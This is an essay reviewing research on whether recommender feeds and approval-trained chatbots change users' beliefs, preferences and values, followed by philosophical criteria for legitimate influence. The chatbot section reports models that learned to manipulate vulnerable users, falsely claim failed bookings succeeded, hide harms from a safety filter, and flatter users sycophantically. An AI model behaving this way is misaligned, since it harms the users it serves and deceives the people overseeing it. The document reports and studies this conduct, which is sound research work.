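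If the ten main outcomes were independent and the rankings affected none of them, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result this unusual. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, though very small. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day each, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform, at least on X.

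These findings conflict less with the earlier null results than the headlines suggest. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the confidence intervals for affective polarization extended about 0.03 SD on either side of the estimates, so those experiments could have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

There is reasonable evidence that a ranking built to change partisan feeling can change it a little, but this does not show that ordinary engagement ranking makes people hate their opponents. Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter selected made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side immediately after reading them, but longer trials of platforms' own rankings have not found a lasting effect.

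### Tastes and lasting values

The most informative experiment on tastes took place on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 users for six months. For each user, they randomly split the 750 films that the site rated as the best match into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It asked users what they expected of some films in the second group, which brought those films to mind without recommending them, and it did neither for the third. Users watched about 3.0% of the films in the first group, 1.4% of those in the second and 1.2% of those in the third.

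Besides reminding people that a film existed, a recommendation made users who were unsure about the film more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. They were also more likely to open the film's details page. This is consistent with Stigler and Becker's view, since the users' tastes could have stayed the same while their information improved. Users also seem to have learned from watching a film what to expect of similar ones. A series of good recommendations can therefore lead people to watch a wider range of films without changing their tastes.

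Aridor and colleagues set out to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of information, but their main results do not test for a lasting change in taste. To test for one, researchers would have to stop the recommendations and later offer people a choice of unfamiliar films with equally informative descriptions. If people who had been recommended many westerns still chose westerns more often than others did, information about particular titles would not explain the difference.

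There is even less evidence about lasting values. The closest measure in the X experiment is partisanship, which did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That is plausible, but seven weeks of data are too few to confirm it.

A 2026 paper, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, judges the feed against users' values and finds that the posts X amplifies conflict with the values of many users, particularly Democrats. It proposes that Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranking counts those replies as engagement, and the feed then shows more such posts. If this is right, the feed can drift away from users' values without those values changing. Nobody has yet tested the explanation causally.

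None of these experiments measured a commitment like Ruth's respect for thrift both before assigning feeds and months after removing them, so they provide almost no evidence either way on whether feeds change lasting values.

### How to read the null results

A three-month trial can miss a change that builds up slowly. Suppose a ranking shifted an attitude by 0.005 SD a month. After three months the shift would be 0.015 SD, too small for even the Facebook experiments to detect, but after five years at a constant pace it would be 0.3 SD. The five-year figure depends heavily on that constant pace, and many effects fade. For example, Piccardi and colleagues recorded lower anger during scrolling, but the difference no longer showed up in their survey afterwards.

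Removing a ranked feed may change nothing, either because the ranking never influenced people or because it has already led them to new accounts or opinions that last after it is gone. The second explanation seems to apply to X. The Facebook and Instagram results fit both explanations, and only an experiment that introduces the ranking to people who have not used it could show which is correct.

The third difficulty is that these trials randomise individuals, while a platform's ranking affects everyone at once. A simple way to write the effect of a new ranking on one person is

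effect = a × (own feed) + b × (share of other users with the new feed)

Here "own feed" is 1 if the person has the new ranking and 0 otherwise. The term b is the effect that reaches people through others, such as friends' changed moods or the posts that politicians write once they learn what the ranking rewards. In a trial, only a tiny share of users have the new feed, and that share is the same for both groups. Comparing the groups therefore measures a, whereas changing the ranking for everyone would have the effect a + b. If a is 0.02 SD and b is 0.10 SD, the trial measures a sixth of the total effect.

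Stray and colleagues expect b to reinforce their result, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. Their experiment could not estimate b, and the lack of an estimate is not evidence of either great harm or no harm. The effect might be zero, or it might work in the opposite direction if creators learned to imitate the style the ranking favoured while staying just as hostile.

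Evidence from outside the trials gives some reason to doubt the strongest claims about how much feeds contribute to polarization. Affective polarization in the United States was rising well before social media existed. Levi Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Affective polarization has also risen in some countries and fallen in others, though feeds have spread to all of them. Feeds may still have contributed substantially in recent years.

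Taking people off a platform is a stronger treatment than changing its ranking, but it has the same limitation, because their friends stay on the platform. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, a broad index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD. Much of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that explained one party's point of view, and there was no clear effect on how warmly they felt towards the parties. A company could measure more of the effect of changing everyone's feed by changing the ranking for whole regions at once, although creators with a national audience would still write for the ranking that most of their readers had.

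## What studies show about chatbots trained on approval

To change Ruth's values, training on approval would first have to teach a chatbot to win approval in ways that don't serve her. The chatbot would then have to do this in real conversations, and those conversations would have to change her commitments. Researchers have studied all of these steps, though mostly with different models and people. The evidence is good for the first step and very thin for the last.

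### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings and used the new version in the next round.

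Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings:

- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- A booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
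- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

The models earned a thumbs-up in different ways. The therapy and politics models told people what they already wanted to hear, and the booking model gave them a false belief. Training rewarded a change in what users chose to do only in the smoking case, which is the closest to the influence incentive described earlier. Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in that case was unrealistic.

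Real users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with two kinds of user. Some had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. A model that can tell the groups apart pleases all users, whereas one that encouraged everyone would please only 2%. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the model could use other cues.

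This makes the harm hard to find. After training, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy model's harmful behaviour hardly declined, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so it looked safer than it was. They also tried having a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

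The experiments establish that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it. Similar results with larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, suggest that the effect was not limited to one small model. The experiments cannot show how often this happens with real people, and they do not show training that slowly reshapes a user. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over as many as ten, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

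### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

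According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the user ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI made the changes all at once, so its early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it agrees with what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier.

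User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave more weight to those trials than to the testers, although asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to check one that has learned to please them. The company later said that putting the trials first was the wrong decision.

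Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it would not protect someone like Alice in the example by Carroll and colleagues, who was sincerely satisfied once her assistant had soothed her health worries.

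The episode is good evidence that training on approval can push a deployed model towards sycophancy. OpenAI's account does not measure lasting effects on users, so the episode provides no evidence about them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

How such behaviour affects people is easier to test, because researchers can randomly assign who talks to an agreeable chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first checked how agreeable existing models were. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. In every post chosen, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models described the poster as not at fault in 51% of cases.

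In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel of this kind, imagined themselves as the person at fault, and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the community. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be sycophantic, and checked that these endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7:

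| Effect of the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the other one | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to the effects. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain why people felt less inclined to apologise. The version Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

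These are strong results for a single conversation, but they have two limitations. Both experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, so some of the gap may come from the less agreeable one making people doubt themselves. Also, participants reported their intentions shortly after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

The experiments also provide little evidence about values. Suppose Ruth forgets her sister's birthday and a chatbot tells her that anyone so busy would have done the same. She may decide that she has nothing to apologise for while still believing that people who hurt their sisters should apologise. The chatbot would then have changed her judgement of this case and her preference about what to do next without changing her standard.

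How agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner is the subject of *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which treats the user as someone who updates beliefs correctly but receives confirming evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose Ruth is 60% sure that a colleague dislikes her, and asks the chatbot about three incidents. Each time it says that the incident fits her suspicion. If she assumes that such a reply is twice as likely when the suspicion is true as when it is false, her odds double three times:

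(0.6 / 0.4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or a probability of about 92%

But if the chatbot would have agreed in either case, its replies carry no information and she should still be 60% sure. She did the arithmetic correctly but mistakenly treated the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence.

The paper tested this in an online experiment where people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI agent's help. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as deliberately supplying confirming evidence. Both made people more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. The experiment showed only a change in belief, and it had a correct answer to measure that change against, which Ruth's quarrels usually lack.

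### Persuasion and the correction of false beliefs

Agreeing with people strengthens their existing views, but chatbots can also argue people out of them. The largest test of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change the person's mind.

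The methods developers used to adapt a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its knowledge of the individual user did. Training specifically for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Supplying many facts and figures was the most effective approach. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between a third and a half of the original effect remained.

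This supports a worry about training on people's reactions, since a developer who rewards a model for changing minds gets one that is more persuasive and less truthful. But commercial chatbots are rewarded for pleasing people, and contradicting people is not an obvious way to please them. The small effect of personal information also suggests that, at least in politics, persuasion did not depend on tailoring arguments to each person. This is consistent with the targeting found by Williams and colleagues, whose model had to identify which users would reward bad advice rather than which arguments would move them.

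The participants rated how much they agreed with statements about policy, and these ratings reflect both beliefs and preferences. Because the persuasion worked mainly through factual claims, the ratings most likely changed because the participants' beliefs changed, as with Ruth and the ambulances.

Chatbots can use this ability to help people by correcting their mistaken beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. This is one of the few effects of a chatbot conversation that has lasted for months.

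However, this benefit came from a model instructed to disagree. The same technology can endorse a conspiracy theory if its training rewards agreement, so the benefit depends on how developers train and instruct the model.

### Weeks of regular use

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on participants who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot repeatedly over several weeks, long enough to show effects that a single conversation cannot. The chatbot consistently made them feel good in the moment. Support from friends and family usually also increases people's intellectual humility and their connection to those close to them, but the researchers found no increase in either. Participants came to find dealing with other people harder and less satisfying.

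If that result holds up, it is a change in preference. Someone who finds her sister tiring compared with a chatbot will rank an evening with her sister lower, even if she values family as much as ever. The change could also reinforce itself, because people who see less of their friends have fewer chances to hear that they are wrong.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with less clear results. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The effects were small and mixed. For example, compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot.

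People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the four weeks. But participants chose how much to use it, and people who are already lonely may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all helps or harms people.

Other research has found benefits. Researchers at the universities of Durham, Cardiff and Manchester analysed five studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. They found that AI companions reduced loneliness when users felt the companion was attentive and did not judge them, the news agency 24.kg reported. The benefit was greatest during temporary upheavals such as moving house or trouble at work. Sycophantic models are also good at making users feel heard without judgement, so a developer who removed sycophancy completely might also remove some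 of the comfort.

None of this work tracked people's lasting commitments, and no trial seems to have measured anything like respect for thrift. In four weeks a habit can form and a friendship can suffer a little, but that is probably too little time for someone to stop respecting thrift.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, without reading them directly. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as a person having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acting against those values. By values they mean deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences.

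A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have had such an effect. They counted an effect as actual only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, for instance by acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actual distortion found |
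|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgements | User regularly asks Claude to decide what is right | User systematically hands over moral judgement | None |
| Actions | User regularly delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% of conversations |

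Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which involved beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and the other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

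Claude rarely invented falsehoods in the worrying conversations about beliefs. More often, users asked Claude to confirm something they suspected, Claude did so emphatically, and users built further on the answer. Some came to believe elaborate theories about surveillance and then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still expressed belief in the theories rather than regret. By contrast, people who had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted sometimes regretted it immediately and said it did not sound like them.

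In thousands of conversations, users asked Claude whether they or someone else had behaved badly, and they usually accepted its verdict. The researchers found no case in the December sample where this had demonstrably led to a judgement foreign to the user's own values. But Sharma and colleagues point out that their method could hardly have found many. A user would have to recognise the problem and say so before the conversation ended, and people whose values have shifted may never notice. The study also defines this harm as a judgement that fails to reflect a person's values. If a user's values changed, their new judgements would match the new values, and the study could not detect the change.

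Users seem to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief also scored above average. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged in a way foreign to their values, probably because these signs often included regret.

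This is the clearest link between real approval data and possible harm, but it is a correlation. People may have given a thumbs-up because Claude handled a difficult letter for them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked them to think for themselves.

Training on approval does not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore avoided the bias in raw user ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour.

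The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise might reflect changes in the models, in who gives ratings or in how willing people are to confide in a chatbot, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The data also come from a changing group of users rather than the same individuals over time, so they cannot show how any user changed.

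Developers can probably reduce sycophancy when they look for it. According to the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, which cites a *New York Times* report, a later Anthropic analysis found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal advice and in 25% of those about relationships. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the previous version.

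### Effects on whole populations

Small effects matter more when a large part of the population has these conversations. In November 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), along with two surveys. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gives the main results. In the previous six months, 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot, compared with 64% of adults. Among users, 12% of adults had asked for advice on relationships or other personal matters, and 9% of children had turned to chatbots for company or someone to talk to.

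Emotional attachment is less common than the paper's title might suggest. Ofcom surveyed 2,081 adults and found that 12% of chatbot users had interacted with an AI character. Half of those felt emotionally connected to it, or about 4% of all adults, but this finding depends on the answers of roughly 160 people. Ofcom also found that people engage more with chatbots that seem human, and that chatbots seem more human to adults the longer they engage with them. The two could reinforce each other, although a survey taken at one time cannot show that they do.

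*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions. Two-thirds said AI had no effect on their friendships, while 7% were withdrawing into relationships with it. Of those surveyed, 78% used ChatGPT, so most of this companionship comes from general-purpose chatbots rather than from apps sold as friends or lovers.

Chatbots may also affect what a population thinks by learning from their users and then influencing them in turn. A simple model shows what this could do. Let x be users' average opinion on some question, on a scale from 0 to 100, and m the opinion that the chatbot's answers express. In each round, users move a fraction h of the way towards the chatbot, and retraining moves the chatbot a fraction k of the way towards users. The two eventually meet at

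(k·x₀ + h·m₀) / (h + k)

where x₀ and m₀ are the starting points. If users start at 40 and the chatbot at 60, with h = 0.02 and k = 0.08, they meet at 44. The chatbot does most of the moving because it adapts four times as fast. If the company never retrained it on users' views, users would end up at 60.

Users also become more alike, which the average does not show. They all move towards the same chatbot, so the differences between them shrink by 2% each round and halve in about 35 rounds. A sycophantic chatbot would instead repeat each user's own opinion back, so users would not move towards one another and might grow more certain of the views that divide them. Training on approval could therefore make a population either more uniform or more entrenched, depending on whether the chatbot learns one popular answer or a different answer for each user.

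There is some evidence that conversations with chatbots are becoming more uniform. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn them again from what users write. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the paper found that the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, and either could narrow the range of topics without changing anyone's beliefs.

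## Telling acceptable influence on values from unacceptable influence

Everyone's values have causes, and Hayek's point about learned tastes applies to commitments too. The difficulty is to say which causes count against a value, and why. Five cases make the proposals easier to compare:

- A school teaches a bored fourteen-year-old to love poetry.
- An advertisement makes a man care about owning an expensive watch.
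- Ruth's feed gives her a hobby, restoring bicycles.
- A chatbot argues a man out of a conspiracy theory.
- Tom complains to a chatbot about his wife every evening for two months. It agrees with him and praises his courage, until he decides that marriage is holding him back and leaves her.

Most people would probably accept the poetry lessons and the argument about the conspiracy theory, object to the flattery, and disagree about the watch and the bicycles. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

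Better information explains only some of these reactions. The man who gives up the conspiracy theory has corrected a mistake. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that when people's values themselves change, the new preferences need not be better informed or more rational than the old ones. Four other criteria might separate the cases: whether the process was manipulative, whether the person endorses the change on reflection, whether they could have resisted or reversed it, and whether it leaves them better off.

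### Whether the process was manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups. Some writers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for example because the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it. A definition limited to hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative but hardly hidden. If the definition instead covers every non-rational influence, it counts dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

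Other writers define manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to the wrong thing. A third group defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as sulking until one gets one's way. Neither definition covers every familiar case, so several philosophers count either trickery or pressure as sufficient for manipulation.

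On this combined view, a teacher whose enthusiasm is honest appeals to pupils' feelings without manipulating them. A watch advertisement that shows the product with admired people suggests a connection that may not exist. The chatbot that argues against the conspiracy theory passes if its facts are true. They may not be, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that making models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Tom's chatbot fails because it kept his attention on his grievances and away from his wife's side of the story.

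Many definitions also require a manipulator with certain intentions, which makes them hard to apply to software. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of an interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could settle on methods that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition avoids this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator disregards whether the influence reveals reasons to the person. This definition fits training on approval well, because a thumbs-up earns the same reward whether the answer gave Tom a good reason or only soothed him.

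A feed has to put something first, so some influence on users is unavoidable, but a company can't use this to justify every deliberate influence. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices, with the example of a passenger on a crowded train. The passenger can't help bumping into others, but may not use this as an excuse to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

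### The fox and the grapes

A preference can be suspect even if nobody manipulated the person who holds it. In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, online edition 2016), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which have adjusted to a restricted set of options. He was questioning utilitarian theory, which judges arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

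The usual objection is that adapting is often sensible. La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to prefer swimming has made no mistake. The fox's mistake was to believe something false about the grapes, which he could have avoided by simply ceasing to want them.

The objection is right about the runner, but a preference can be reasonable to have and still be a poor justification for the restriction that produced it. Suppose a housebound woman comes to prefer a companion chatbot to visitors because no visitors come. This may be the best she can do, and she may be right to value the chatbot. But the council still can't cite her contentment as a reason to end its visiting service, because the lack of visitors caused that contentment.

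### Whether the person endorses the change

Perhaps people can separate sensible adaptation from sour grapes by judging their own preferences. Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own preference after considering it and how it arose. The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order volitions, which are wishes about which desires should move one to act. Teaching notes from Pomona College illustrate the theory with an unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wants a different will from the one he has. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. On this account, Ruth's hobby is her own if she wants her love of old bicycles to move her to act.

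The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two difficulties. One is that to "identify" with a desire could mean merely admitting that one has it, which an addict can do, or approving of it, which is too much to ask, since people are responsible for many traits they dislike. The other is that a second-order judgement may be no more authentic than the desire it concerns. If a third-order judgement is needed to authenticate it, then a fourth is needed to authenticate the third, and so on without end.

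John Christman responded by bringing in the history of the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman set out in 1991. In plainer words, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
- their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
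- their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman's 2009 version, which Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*, concerns people's basic commitments, so it suits values better. It requires that people would not be alienated from a commitment if they reflected, without distortion, on how they came to have it. People are alienated from a commitment when they feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of their lives. This requirement is weaker than wholehearted approval, and Quante thinks it may be too weak if only deep alienation counts. He would rather treat people as autonomous by default, so that anyone who doubts this has to give a reason.

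Ruth's hobby would probably pass Christman's test. If she learned that the feed kept showing her restorations because they kept her watching, she might be annoyed with the company and still love the bicycles. The watch might lose its appeal once its owner understands the advertisement. Ruth's loss of respect for thrift is a harder case. In January she would have resisted the change if she had seen it happening, but by December she has no standard left by which to regret it, so her approval then is weak evidence that the change was good.

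### Whether the person could have resisted or reversed it

Nora Ammann judges how someone acquires a value rather than the value itself. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* (2023), she calls a value change illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine the change for themselves and to correct its course. In her examples, people come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel suspects he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to instil a love of jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so any objection to Elsa's case must concern how she acquired it. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system supplies one jazz video after another. Ammann considers this case ambiguous because Finley was passive but not coerced. Ruth's case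 is much like Finley's.

Daniel's efforts resemble what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she argues that people can acquire new values through their own work. This differs both from becoming more consistent in the values they already had and from having their values changed for them. It helps explain why compulsory poetry lessons can be acceptable. The school can make the pupil attend, but she has to do much of the work of coming to love the poems.

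A prediction system can narrow people's values without anyone meaning harm. Ammann builds on the idea of performative power, a measure of how far a firm's algorithm can change its users' behaviour. An ordinary predictor takes behaviour as given, but one with performative power can also become more accurate by steering people towards what it predicts. In her example, an AI assistant improves its performance by narrowing a person's tastes until they always ask for burger and fries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person wants a burger on 60% of evenings and something unpredictable otherwise. An assistant that always predicts a burger is right 60% of the time. If the person's tastes narrow until they want a burger on 95% of evenings, its accuracy rises to 95% without it modelling them any better, and the person has lost an interest in unfamiliar food.

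In a reply beneath the essay, a researcher who co-wrote the 2022 simulation study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues disputes that such systems generally make people more predictable. Most recommenders select whatever the user is most likely to engage with now, and clickbait can make people less predictable later. A system could even benefit from constantly changing someone's values, provided they stayed within a range that earned it high rewards. Ammann accepted that the pressure towards predictability depends partly on the business around the predictor. Her example therefore shows that predictors can narrow values in this way, but not that they all do. The researcher also argues that good intentions would not solve the problem, because even a benevolent company would struggle to specify which changes are legitimate.

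Reversibility is an imperfect standard. Having a child can change people's values in ways they cannot undo, and many are glad of it. An exit may also be hard to use. Ruth can delete her app, but *Digital Addiction* suggests that many people find it hard to cut down without help.

The option to leave must also last. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's argument that full autonomy requires control over both how one acquires an attitude and whether one keeps it. Tom can reconsider his view of marriage at any time, but if the divorce is final and his wife has moved on, changing his mind will not restore the marriage.

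### Whether the person is better off

Benefit to the person is hard to use as a test because a change in their values can also change the standard by which they would measure it. This happened when Ruth lost her respect for thrift. Her savings, health or friendships might show whether the loss did her good, but someone would first have to decide that these are what count.

A good result also does not excuse every method. In one of the encyclopedia's examples of manipulation, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. She is better off and he has supported her own decision, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help. Leaving might likewise be good for Tom if his wife had been abusing him. Flattery would still be a poor way to persuade him, because the chatbot would have said much the same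 to a man with a kind wife.

The table applies the four criteria to the five cases.

| Case | Free of manipulation? | Endorsed on reflection? | Could resist or reverse it? | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and poetry | Mostly, though grades apply pressure | Often, but perhaps only years later | Must attend, but need not love poetry | Probably |
| Watch advertisement | Only if it mainly informs | Doubtful once he understands its appeal | Yes, fairly easily | Unclear |
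| Feed and hobby | Unclear, as the reason for the ranking is hidden | Probably | Yes, though habit makes it harder | Probably, unless it costs her too much time |
| Chatbot and conspiracy theory | Yes, if its facts are true | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Chatbot and marriage | No | Yes, at least for now | The opinion, yes; the divorce, perhaps not | Depends on the marriage |

The flattery does better than the poetry lessons if the criterion is endorsement at the time, because Tom approves of his new outlook and the bored pupil doesn't yet approve of anything. The manipulation criterion best matches common reactions to these five cases, but it misses adaptive preferences. It therefore makes sense to look more closely at an influence that fails any criterion, without requiring an acceptable influence to pass all four.

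### When the system also shapes the reflection

Tom approves of his new values partly because the chatbot spent two months giving him reasons to. The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy notes the same problem with oppression and manipulation, which can taint people's reflective judgements as much as their desires. Christman's requirement that nothing distort the reflection is reasonable, but applying it requires an independent way of recognising distortion.

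Suppose half of all value changes of a certain kind are good for people, and that people later endorse 90% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones. If someone endorses a change, the probability that it was good rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. But if the system that causes the bad changes also leads people to endorse 90% of them, the probability stays at 50%, so even sincere endorsement is no evidence that a change was good.

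The objection applies to education too. A school that teaches a love of poetry also teaches the standards by which its pupils will later judge poetry. If any influence on a person's reflection were enough to discredit a value, every upbringing would discredit the values it taught. A more workable response is to look for judgements that the AI system has had less opportunity to shape.

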